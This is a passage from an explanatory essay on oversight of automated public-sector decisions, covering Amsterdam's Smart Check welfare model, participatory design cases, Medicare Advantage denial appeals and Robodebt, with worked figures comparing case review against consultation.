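The second objection was that the software would score all 1,000 of every 1,000 applicants to find about 30 frauds, based on the council's figure that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. This objection is weaker than it looks because Smart Check was also meant to find honest mistakes that could leave people in debt, and caseworkers already read every file. But the council was weighing the whole project against its benefit to recipients. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project.

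The city removed age and other variables that might introduce bias, used fewer variables overall and took more care to show that it used personal data responsibly, but it did not stop the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported the idea, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system. He may have been right, but if a consultation can only change a system's design, the people consulted have no say in whether the system exists.

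### Who should bear the mistakes?

Two months after the council's advice, the city tested its first model and found it was biased. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. A flag counts as wrong if the application did not need investigation.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
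| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest a bias against foreigners and the fourth a bias against Dutch nationals. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. This was a reasonable choice, but officials had to judge which unfairness matters most, and testing could not settle that.

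Improving one measure can worsen another. Among 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged 530, 177 of them wrongly and about 353 correctly. Suppose the city cut the wrong flags to 137, matching the rate for Dutch applicants, and still found the same 353. Then 28% of flags on non-Dutch applicants would be wrong, against nearly 40% of flags on Dutch applicants, and the gap on the fourth measure would double from about six percentage points to twelve. As Lighthouse Reports explains, some such trade-off is unavoidable when the groups differ in how often their applications need investigation.

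The developers tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data. They gave more weight to Western nationals whose applications had needed investigation and less to non-Western nationals in the same position, and did the reverse for applications that had been in order. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and the need for investigation. Afterwards, the two groups had almost the same share of wrong flags. But the gap on the fourth measure grew, and so did the existing gap between full-time parents, whom the city had not examined as a group, and other applicants.

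Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that such corrections could hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. He asked officials to drop the project because he thought people's past behaviour was not a legitimate basis for judging what they would do next.

The same tests showed that the city's caseworkers also wrongly flagged some groups more than others, which the city had not known. In their case the groups were women and Dutch nationals. Few organisations measure the bias of the process they plan to replace, and the city deserves credit for doing so.

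### The pilot and the decision to stop

The elected city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it. Over the following months the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model.

In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners, so the bias had returned in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations mostly rose and that they were hardly more likely than before to uncover a problem. It suspects that the threshold for flagging people was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the model greatly overestimated how many people needed investigation. A higher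 threshold would have reduced investigations, but nobody has a good explanation for the reversed bias.

In the city's own, more favorable account, the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account is easier to check because Lighthouse published its figures, although the city calculated them for Lighthouse and could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. According to Lighthouse, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so neither account is based on a comparison of caseworkers and the model on the same applications.

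De Zwart formally recommended an end to the project in early November. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The project team had wanted about another year to improve the model. In April 2024 the city council endorsed Groot Wassink's decision. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

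The Participation Council had recommended the same outcome 20 months earlier, but it is doubtful how much its advice contributed. The advice clearly changed the list of variables, but the city carried on until its own pilot went wrong and a politician faced having to defend the result. Open Research Amsterdam claims only that the city council's concerns "reflected" those of the Participation Council.

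Stopping also left the old process in place. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the decision "a bit like no decision", since the caseworkers are biased as well. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council who has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, replied that her group had always said so. She and other advocates had wanted the city to work on other problems that a bias test would not have detected, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living, the duty to document every change in circumstances and the distrust that recipients feel from officials.

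### What became of the council

Benefit claimants generally have no right to be consulted, but the Netherlands is an exception. Its Participation Act requires each municipality to set out how claimants or their representatives can give early advice on policy, with information and support. In January 2024, two months after the Smart Check pilot ended, Amsterdam abolished its Participation Council. According to the explanation attached to Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly. There is no evidence that the council's advice on Smart Check was the reason, though the timing invites suspicion.

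The city created a successor a year later under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). The new council may advise on policy at its own initiative, and the city's executive must inform it in good time and explicitly consider its advice. The executive also appoints the members and the chair, and may disregard requested advice that arrives after six weeks, or ten weeks if the council postpones once. Members receive only an allowance for expenses. Nobody who sat on the old council can join, so the new one loses van der Vliet's experience. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) amended the rules to guarantee claimants or their organisations at least six of up to 12 seats.

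Both councils belong around the placation rung of Arnstein's ladder. The duty to weigh advice is worth having because it makes the advice harder for an executive to ignore. But the duty would not have prevented the Smart Check pilot, because the city did weigh the 2022 advice and disagreed with it.

### A food-donation rule built from votes

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues gave participants more influence in *WeBuildAI* (2019). They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops to organisations that feed people. Staff chose where each donation went, and a nearby organisation was often not the neediest.

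The researchers asked donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's employees to help build a rule for allocating donations. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, local poverty, time since their last donation and other factors. Software used these choices to model how that person weighed the factors. Participants could also write their own scoring rules and choose whichever of the two they thought represented them better. When a donation arrived, each person's model ranked the possible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda count combined the rankings.

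With three recipients, the Borda count gives a recipient two points each time it is ranked first, one point for second and none for third. Suppose three models rank a nearby church first, a shelter second and a school third, while two models rank the shelter first, the school second and the church third. The shelter gets seven points, the church six and the school two. The shelter wins, although most models rank the church first, because two models rank the church last and no model ranks the shelter last.

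In a test on past donations, the combined rule sent more food to poorer areas than staff had, without longer drives. The exercise also exposed inconsistencies in staff decisions, which a reviewer handling one donation at a time would have trouble noticing. Participants felt that their models represented them, and they became more aware of how such software works.

Participants' answers went directly into the rule, so they had a real share in setting it. The charity had also agreed to cooperate, and nobody was trying to catch anyone else cheating. Participants gave the largest share of the vote to the charity's own staff because they trusted the staff's overall view. The people who ate the food had no group of their own. The researchers had already decided to have software match donations to recipients and had chosen the factors it could consider, so participants could not vote for, say, a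 fixed weekly delivery to each shelter.

### Ten years of argument about kidneys

The United States has far fewer donated kidneys than people who need a transplant, and a national formula decides who is offered a kidney. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how doctors, patients and officials spent about ten years replacing the old formula, which gave a lot of weight to waiting time.

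An early proposal for allocating kidneys would have ranked patients largely by how many extra years of life a transplant was likely to give them. This would have saved the most years in total, but it favoured the young, as the experts already knew. At a public hearing in Dallas in 2007, Clive Grawe, a patient with an inherited kidney disease, objected that people like him had looked after themselves for years to delay needing a transplant. Under the proposal, they would have been older when they needed one and lost their place to someone younger. He gave the experts a reason to think the formula unfair that did not depend on how accurate its forecasts were.

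The committee dropped that proposal. It later proposed matching most kidneys to recipients of similar age, but abandoned that plan after federal officials raised concerns about age discrimination. Under the formula that took effect in December 2014, the 20% of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the 20% of adults likely to live longest with them. Waiting time still matters a great deal for the rest. It now includes time on dialysis before a patient is put on the list, which helps patients whose doctors refer them late, including many Black patients.

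It is hard to say how much of this was due to patients. Lawyers and doctors had more influence than any speaker at a hearing, and medical professionals did most of the talking throughout. But unlike in Amsterdam, analysts simulated each proposal and published forecasts of who would gain and lose, so people could debate the consequences before anyone suffered them. Afterwards, they published the actual results. It also helped that there had to be some rule for allocating kidneys, whereas Amsterdam could do without Smart Check.

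### Families and child-welfare scores

Families given child protection scores in parts of the United States have had much less effect. For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Anna Brown and colleagues held workshops with 83 people, including families, agency staff and service providers. Participants were uncomfortable with the scores mainly because they already distrusted the agencies that would use them. The researchers thought better communication could reduce this discomfort, but a more accurate score would not address the distrust.

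In *Imagining New Futures beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare* (2022), Logan Stapleton and colleagues asked 35 people who had been through the child welfare system or worked in it whether agencies should use predictive scores at all. The participants feared that the scores would repeat or worsen existing problems. They proposed using data to support families instead, and suggested remedies that needed little or no technology.

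Neither study's main findings include any change an agency made in response. Both were research projects, and a finding in a conference paper puts little pressure on a county. The families' objections are also hard to reconcile with the trial by Grimon and Mills, in which social workers with access to a score appeared to protect children better. Both may be right, and a county that relied on only one source would miss something important. The trial counted children's hospital visits, not how parents experience being scored, and the parents in a workshop cannot speak for a child who is in danger at home.

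### Mapping hazards without applicants

In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) consulted people who help claimants professionally. The study examined Avola, a program that a Dutch municipality uses to help caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. Avola applies rules that people translated from the law, and it does not learn from data. The municipality describes it in a public register of algorithms.

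The study had eight participants: four municipal employees, two staff of a municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city, and two people from civil society organisations. Six took part in three-hour workshops where they corrected and extended a large printed map of Avola and the systems and processes around it, from databases to complaint channels. The researchers then used a method from industrial safety engineering that starts from a loss, such as a wrongly refused benefit, and works back through the controls that should have prevented it.

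The participants noticed several hazards that were not apparent from the register. An ombudsman employee suggested that a check could fail because the government's data on a resident were out of date. One civil society participant pointed out that, despite the register's emphasis on the caseworker's final say, it could not show the conditions in which she exercised it. Time pressure and the need to write a justification that quality staff would check might both discourage her from disagreeing with Avola. The worry is plausible, given what happened in Poland's job centres, but the researchers did not observe caseworkers or measure how often they disagreed.

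They read the municipality's unpublished assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights. In response to a question about error rates, someone had written that errors happen but are so marginal "that no number can be attached" to them. If nobody counts errors and staff handle each complaint separately, a mistake in how Avola applies the law could affect many claimants without anyone connecting their cases.

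De Troya and colleagues report no resulting change to Avola, and their participants included no welfare applicants. They argue that people often know they have suffered an injustice but need technical or legal help to prove it, which ombudsmen and advocates can supply. The two ombudsman staff were less convinced by the exercise and added little to the map. One observed that their work concerns "the human interest", whereas the map concerns a system. This suggests that intermediaries are good at finding missing safeguards, but that judging, for example, whether Avola's rules are humane takes somebody who lives under them.

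### Criticisms of participation

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues criticise the growing enthusiasm for consultation and warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation points to the people it has involved to make a system look legitimate. Abeba Birhane and colleagues are more hopeful in *Power to the People?* (2022), but they also fear that organisations will co-opt participation, and they ask who is supposed to benefit from it. Their examples include Māori efforts to keep control of recordings of their own language, which rank much higher on Arnstein's ladder than most consultations.

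Some criticisms concern who takes part, because people with time, confidence and strong feelings are the most likely to volunteer. De Koning's complaint about emotion is one such criticism, and the views of 15 council members do not show what Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients thought of Smart Check. The city could have surveyed a random sample of recipients for a small part of what it spent. That would have shown roughly how many shared the council's objections, although some people will decline every invitation.

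Unpaid effort is easier to remedy. Sloane and colleagues point out that participation is work, and that developers often use it without paying or crediting the participants. If each of the 15 members in Amsterdam had spent eight hours on each of the three meetings, including reading, paying them €20 an hour would have cost €7,200, a little over 1% of the project's estimated cost. An office would also have to make sure that the payment did not reduce the members' benefits. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich raises a deeper objection in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). He argues that participation takes resources that not everybody has, so more of it can create new injustices, and that it may duplicate the work of elected bodies. Pay partly answers the first point. As for the second, Amsterdam's elected council heard about Smart Check only when the pilot was about to start, long after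 the Participation Council had objected.

Organised groups may also speak for people who never chose them. Reinier van Zutphen, then the Dutch national ombudsman, complained that municipalities were replacing client councils for welfare recipients with general advisory councils on social policy. MBR (2023), an advisory body in Ridderkerk, quotes him as calling the replacement a surrogate. Rules can limit this problem. Amsterdam's new council allows each organisation at most one seat and aims for an equal split between organisations and individual claimants. But individuals without an organisation's support can find it hard to challenge a city's experts, so an office that excluded organised groups would probably hear less criticism.

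Another criticism is that developers frame the question too narrowly to allow the most important answers. In *Beyond Predictions*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) propose a general method for building several parties' interests into software. Each party scores every combination of action and outcome from 0 to 1, and a compromise rule picks an action. For example, a benefits office and a claimant might each score three ways of handling a doubtful claim.

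| | Refuse | Ask for documents | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Office | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The software pays if the rule is to maximise the total, but requests documents if the rule is to make the less satisfied party as satisfied as possible. Whoever chooses the rule therefore has as much influence on the outcome as the claimant's scores. The claimant also cannot use the table to propose that the software stop using a three-month average. Vineis and colleagues allow "synthesized" scores, so a developer could run the method without consulting anyone, though they see particular value in scores from real consultation. They acknowledge other researchers' criticism that many such projects collect people's preferences once and give them no part in how the system is run afterwards.

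The questions put to people can be just as narrow in an ordinary meeting. The Dutch city of Amersfoort wanted to use an AI assistant to write up conversations between neighbourhood social teams and residents, and asked its sounding board on digital ethics for advice. The first of the city's three questions, in Klankbordgroep Digitale Ethiek's *Inzet AI-assistent voor gespreksverslaglegging wijkteams Amersfoort* (2025), was how to give residents enough trust to consent. The others concerned unwanted effects and what later evaluations should study. None was about whether the city should use the assistant. An office can fix this at no cost by first asking what the problem is and whether software would help, provided it asks before it signs a contract.

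Better design does less to prevent officials from using consultation as cover. A short entry on the city's research platform says the Participation Council gave "valuable input" on Smart Check's design and use, but omits that the council advised the city to stop. The platform's longer account does report this advice. An office could promise in advance to publish all advice in full and answer each point in writing. That would make such omissions more embarrassing, but officials who are free to reject the advice could keep the promise and still go ahead. Even rejected advice can be useful later, because it gives councillors and journalists a record of what the office knew.

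To prevent that, the office would have to give up some control. For example, it could agree to introduce a scoring system over the client council's objection only if the elected council votes for it in public. Claimants would still not have the last word, and arguably they should not have it over taxpayers' money. In Amsterdam, this rule would have brought the argument about Smart Check before elected politicians in spring 2022, about a year before the software's flags began to affect applicants.

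## Can individual appeals make up for weak review?

A claimant who had no say in the three-month average can still appeal if the office uses it to refuse her claim. Appeals bring in facts that a reviewer often lacks. For example, the man whose claim the office matched to a stranger's payroll record knows where he works and can quickly correct the error. He can also demand reasons for the refusal.

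If appeals worked well enough, an office might hardly need careful reviewers. It could refuse claims quickly and rely on people who were wrongly refused to appeal. Whether this is safe depends on how many of them appeal and what happens when they do.

### What an appeal requires

People have to know about a decision before they can appeal it, and many of those accused of fraud through Michigan's MIDAS software did not know.

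They also need an explanation they can use. A notice that says "your income exceeds the limit" does little to help the man with the common name, but one that lists the employer and the monthly pay would show him the mistake. The fruit picker's figures are correct, so she needs to know that the office averages three months of income, and why. Otherwise, she might spend her appeal arguing about payslips that nobody disputes. Yurrita (2023) argues in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that people who contest decisions need this second kind of explanation, which covers the reasons for building and using the system as well as the outcome.

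People who appeal also need time, evidence and some confidence that the office could be wrong. Finally, the adjudicator must be free to depart from the software's output. An adjudicator who sees the same score as the first reviewer and must justify every reversal to the same manager provides a review that is weak for the same reasons.

The losses at each of these steps compound. Suppose wrongly refused claimants must learn of the decision, understand it, find the time to object, feel confident enough to do so and reach a free adjudicator. If 80% of those who reach each step get past it, only about 33% (0.8⁵) end up with the right result.

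### Denials in Medicare Advantage

Some of the best figures on appeals come from American health insurance. Medicare is the public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over, and more than half of its members now choose a private version called Medicare Advantage. Its insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before providing a treatment.

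According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a health policy research organisation, insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 80.7% of those at least partly. Of every 1,000 denials, appeals therefore corrected

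1,000 × 0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 93.

Insurers upheld another 22 on appeal, and nobody appealed the remaining 885.

Newer figures are less complete. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025. Insurers do not have to publish how many appeals they receive, so nobody can calculate the share of all denials corrected on appeal that year. If patients still appealed 11.5% of denials, appeals would have corrected about 77 in every 1,000. The newer figure covers only non-urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by each insurer's membership, so the drop from 81% to 67% may not mean that insurers have become stricter.

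These figures include denials of every kind, so they don't measure AI's mistakes. KFF points out that some requests may simply have lacked a required document. WTOP News' *What to Do When Medicare Advantage Plans Deny Coverage* (2026) explains that AI may support a decision but cannot deny coverage without a clinician's involvement. The published data don't show how many denials began with a software recommendation.

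The numbers also vary with the type of care. In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department published two reports on care after a hospital stay, based on requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. The table shows the reports' figures alongside the overall figures for 2024. The reports' figures are as given in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

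| Type of care | Share of requests denied | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Denials corrected per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 93 |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 171 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 133 |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 130 |

Patients who win an appeal can still be harmed by the delay. The first denial delayed this care by five or six days on average, which may matter a great deal to someone recovering from a stroke. Medicare Advantage members have 65 days to ask the insurer to reconsider, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Medicare Advantage Rule Limits Reversal of Approved Hospital Stays*, but a patient who is ready to leave hospital needs an answer much sooner.

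HealthDay's *She Struggled To Get A Lifesaving Drug* (2026) describes Margaret Hvatum, who has an immune disorder and changed insurers at the start of the year. Her new insurer refused to pay for the antibodies she had relied on for more than a decade, and she missed several weekly doses. She then developed an infection that led to a night in hospital and more than $18,000 in charges, which the insurer also refused to pay. She might have caught the infection anyway, but reversing the refusal later could not have given her the doses she missed in January.

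### The denials that nobody appeals

The 81% success rate may not apply to the 885 denials that nobody appealed. If it did, another 714 denials would have been wrong. Lawyers for patients made a similar assumption in a 2023 class action against UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. They alleged that a predictive tool used by its subsidiary naviHealth had an error rate of 90%, because patients who challenged denials won more than 90% of the time.

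This reasoning fails because people do not choose at random which denials to appeal. A doctor is more likely to spend an hour on an appeal if the patient's records are strong. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 denials are wrong. If 93 of those 300 patients appeal and win, and 22 of the other 700 appeal and lose, the published rates would be the same as they are now. But appeals would leave 207 wrong denials uncorrected, instead of the 714 that this reasoning implies.

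The inspector general's figures fit this explanation. Appeals succeeded less often for the types of care with more appeals, as one would expect if people appeal their strongest cases first. But three types of care are too few to establish this, and they differ in many other ways.

A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was unreasonable, because the doctor may have since supplied a missing document. KFF suggests that insurers may also reverse denials for strategic reasons, because rejected appeals go automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there harms insurers' public quality ratings. An insurer may also wrongly uphold a denial. An earlier inspector general's review, cited by WTOP News, found that 13% of denials met the criteria of original Medicare. That is far below 81%, although the review addressed a narrower question and covered an earlier period.

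Independent clinicians could estimate the true error rate by checking a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would give an estimate accurate to within about five percentage points, which would be much more informative than another year of overturn rates.

In the benefits office, the reviewer who sees little more than a score leaves 95 of the 100 wrong refusals in place each month, while the one who can telephone claimants leaves 20. For appeals to make up the difference, they would have to correct 75 of the 95, or 79%. Even if every justified appeal succeeded, about four in five of those 95 claimants would have to appeal.

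Nobody can tell whether Medicare Advantage comes close to this. If 130 of every 1,000 denials are wrong, appeals could correct up to 72% of the wrong ones, but if 300 are wrong, the maximum falls to 31%. Appeals also correct only wrongful denials. The weaker reviewer pays 45 people a month who do not qualify, and they have no reason to appeal.

### Feeling fairly treated

Some people value an appeal even if it cannot change the result. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They gave students a task and set a goal for it. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenters set the goal, some only afterwards, when it was too late to influence the goal, and others not at all.

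Students who spoke before the decision thought the procedure was fairest, and those who spoke afterwards still thought it was fairer than those who could not speak. A feeling of control explained only part of this benefit. People seem to take an invitation to speak as a sign of respect, which supports the argument from dignity. An office could therefore also make claimants feel better about its decisions by holding hearings that never change them.

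In a more recent study, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) told 267 people recruited online about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had refused her a loan. They separated the effects of explanation, review and appeal by varying whether the bank explained the refusal, whether a human oversaw the software and whether Kim could contest the decision.

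Explanations made participants think the bank had informed Kim more fairly, and a right to contest made them think the procedure was fairer. The researchers found no effect of human oversight on perceived fairness, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence that there was none. In an exploratory analysis, oversight slightly reduced participants' confidence that the process was consistent and unbiased. In written comments, 75 participants asked for more human involvement, including some whose version already had a human overseer. Many apparently wanted Kim to be able to talk to someone, which an unseen reviewer does not allow.

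Participants thought Kim had little say in the process even when she could contest the decision. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated her voice at −1.84 when she could not contest it and at −0.81 or −0.65, depending on the type of appeal, when she could. They were more ready to believe that an appeal could correct a mistake than that it gave her a say. Participants were judging a stranger's loan and never saw how an appeal ended, so people who have lost money and then won or lost an appeal might answer differently.

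Other experiments have produced mixed results. Yurrita and colleagues cite one in which no appeal design made people think a decision was fairer. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier research, describes experiments in which explanations raised perceived fairness when they showed that an outcome was equal and lowered it when they showed that it was uneven. A lower rating may therefore mean that an explanation has worked. If the fruit picker learns how the average affects seasonal workers, she ought to think the decision less fair.

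An office should therefore measure satisfaction and accuracy separately. To measure accuracy, it could give independent adjudicators a sample of decided appeals without telling them the original result. Lind and colleagues' experiment is also a reason to hear claimants before refusing them. A telephone call before the decision would probably feel fairer than an appeal, and would let the man with the common name correct his record before he missed a payment.

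### When one appeal changes the system

An organisation can lose appeals for years without changing its rule. In 2017 members of the Australian tribunal that heard welfare appeals, including the legal scholar Terry Carney, ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a Robodebt debt. The department did not challenge those rulings in court, and the tribunal did not normally publish decisions at that level. The tribunal set aside the debts of recipients who won, but the department kept sending the same kind of notice to others.

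Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, then brought test cases, in which a court's ruling on one person's claim can settle the law for many. The government reduced Madeleine Masterton's debt to zero before the court could rule, so the court had little left to decide. The lawyers brought a second case for Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averaging alone. A test case can correct a rule error, but it needs a client and lawyers who will keep going after the other side offers to settle.

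A group complaint can reveal a pattern that no single appellant could see, as the Uber drivers' complaint did. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, explains in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* that it and its partners asked the inspector general for the two reports on care after a hospital stay. They thought statistics covering all prior authorisation requests hid what was happening to their patients.

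HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. It also found that naviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, while insurers that processed requests themselves denied 11%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. A regulator can use these differences to decide where to investigate, but they do not prove that naviHealth's software was at fault, since its patients may have differed from the others.

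Publishing a pattern of denials doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* recommended that the agency running Medicare collect data on individual requests and investigate why denial rates vary so much. The agency neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations, and the inspector general lists both as unimplemented. Campaigners can still use the data. The American Academy of Pain Medicine's *Seniors Act and Medicare Advantage Prior Authorization* (2026), for example, cites insurers' published denial rates to support a bill that would reform prior authorization.

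The data insurers publish on appeals is of limited use. According to KFF, an insurer that reports that 0% of appeals succeeded may have rejected all of them or received none. Insurers also don't have to give the reasons for reversals. A benefits office could learn from its appeals by recording why decisions were reversed and looking for reasons that recur. If an adjudicator set the three-month average aside for one fruit picker, the office could reopen every refusal of someone whose season had just ended, without waiting for them to appeal.

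### Who appeals

Critics argue that appeals favour people with the most time, education and help. A retired accountant may easily write a letter that somebody with two jobs and poor English could not finish. Suppose the benefits office wrongly refuses 50 people who have access to an adviser and 50 who do not. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second appeal, and all the appeals succeed, 30 wrong refusals remain in the first group and 45 in the second. The appeals have helped both groups but created an inequality that the software did not. If the office used successful appeals to decide what to fix next, it would also learn more about the problems of people with advisers, because they would account for four times as many of those appeals.

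People with fewer resources may need appeals more often. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* found that American insurers denied 2.11% of claims from households earning under $30,000 a year, compared with 1.02% from those earning $100,000 or more. Denials for billing errors were nearly twice as common for the least educated patients as for the most educated. The study did not measure who appealed, so it supports only half of the critics' argument.

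Doctors can appeal for their patients, which helps patients who could not appeal on their own but makes the result depend on the hospital. *Insurance Denials and Patient Treatment in a Large Academic Radiation Oncology Center* notes that the center's success in overturning denials may not be typical, partly because hospitals differ in size and financial staff.

An office can pay for independent advisers who help people understand a decision and write the appeal. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found that people affected by automated decisions wanted similar help, and wanted it to be clear who was responsible. The office could also accept appeals by telephone, look for missing records itself and keep paying existing claimants until it has heard them. The US Supreme Court similarly held in *Goldberg v. Kelly*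 (1970) that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments.

If appeals were automatic, people would not have to request them. In Medicare Advantage, a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its denial on a first appeal. Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, does not require this. The inspector general has suggested that automatic review encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to consider first appeals more carefully, which may help explain why they reverse more denials at that stage. But someone still has to make the first appeal, so automatic review does not help with the 885 in every 1,000 denials that nobody challenges.

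The benefits office could go further and send every refusal to an independent adjudicator. After weak review, about 950 of the 1,000 flagged claims would still end in refusal. At 15 minutes per claim, adjudicating them would take nearly 240 hours a month, almost as long as properly reviewing all 1,000 flagged claims before anyone lost a payment.

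## Which problems call for review and which for consultation?

Reviewing every flag properly would not change a bad rule, nor would sending every refusal to an adjudicator. The benefits office has a limited budget, so it has to decide how much to spend on checking cases and how much on asking claimants about the rules.

| | Review | Consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors it can find | Mostly case errors, among the cases that reach the reviewer | Mostly rule errors, including harm to people who never apply, if the office invites them |
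| Timing | After the software produces an output, usually before it takes effect | Ideally before the office adopts a rule, and again while it runs |
| Cost per case | Minutes of staff time for every case, every month | A large cost at the start, then almost nothing |
| Knowledge of the facts | The file, and whatever the claimant adds | Participants' own lives, but nobody else's file |
| Breadth of perspective | One official | Several people, though the office may invite the wrong ones |
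| Independence from the deployer | Low, because the deployer employs the reviewer | Higher, but the deployer usually sets the questions |
| Speed of remedy | The same day, for one person | Months, for everyone, if the deployer agrees |
| Who answers for the result | The deployer, though the reviewer may take the blame | The deployer, since participants usually only advise |

The office can find out whether it needs review or consultation more by sampling wrong refusals and checking whether accurate records would have changed each result. If they would have, a reviewer could have caught the mistake. If the records were already accurate, the problem is probably in the rule.

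### Forty case errors and sixty rule errors

So far, all 100 of the office's wrong flags have been case errors, equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that only 40 are case errors, and that the other 60 arise because the software counts travel refunds as income. A care worker pays for petrol to drive between clients, and her employer reimburses her. The refund leaves her no richer but takes her over the limit. Her payslips are accurate, so a reviewer who applies the office's definition of income will confirm the refusal. The office now counts these 60 refusals as wrong because it judges them by the benefit's purpose. It has not yet considered the fruit picker, whose refusal is still among the 900 it counts as right.

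Ignoring wrongful overrides, reviewers who catch half of the case errors correct 20. A consultation that gets the rule changed removes up to 60. If h is the share of case errors that reviewers catch and q is the share of rule errors that the consultation removes, the number of errors left each month is

40 × (1 − h) + 60 × (1 − q).

Even perfect reviewers would leave 60 errors, and a perfect consultation without review would leave 40. The consultation can also fail, as the last three rows of the next table show.

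| | Case errors left | Rule errors left | New errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Review alone | 20 | 60 | 0 | 80 |
| Consultation alone | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Both | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Both, but the office ignores the advice | 20 | 60 | 0 | 80 |
| Both, but the new rule exempts only bus and train fares | 20 | 45 | 0 | 65 |
| Both, but the new rule exempts every travel payment | 20 | 0 | 50 | 70 |

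If the office ignores the advice, the result is the same as with review alone. With these numbers, a consultation needs a one-in-three chance of getting the rule fully corrected to remove as many errors, on average, as review does.

Participants can propose a rule that is too narrow or too broad. A panel of people who commute by bus might ask the office to exempt only fares, which would help 15 of the 60. A more generous panel might ask it to exempt anything labelled "travel", including flat car allowances that some employers pay in place of wages. The office would then pay 50 people who do not qualify, and reviewers could not catch these payments because the software would no longer flag the claims.

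The time it takes to change the rule also matters. If it takes six months, the office makes 1,200 errors in the first year with neither safeguard, 960 with review alone, 840 with consultation alone and 600 with both. Until the rule changes, review is the only protection claimants have.

A reviewer who spends nine minutes on each of 1,000 flags works 150 hours a month to correct 20 errors, or 7.5 hours per error. If the consultation takes 700 hours of staff and participants' time, the 360 errors it removes in the second half of the year take about two hours each. It removes another 720 the following year with no additional time. This comparison depends on the mix of errors. If 90 of the 100 were case errors and 10 were rule errors, review would take about three hours per error in the first year and consultation nearly 12.

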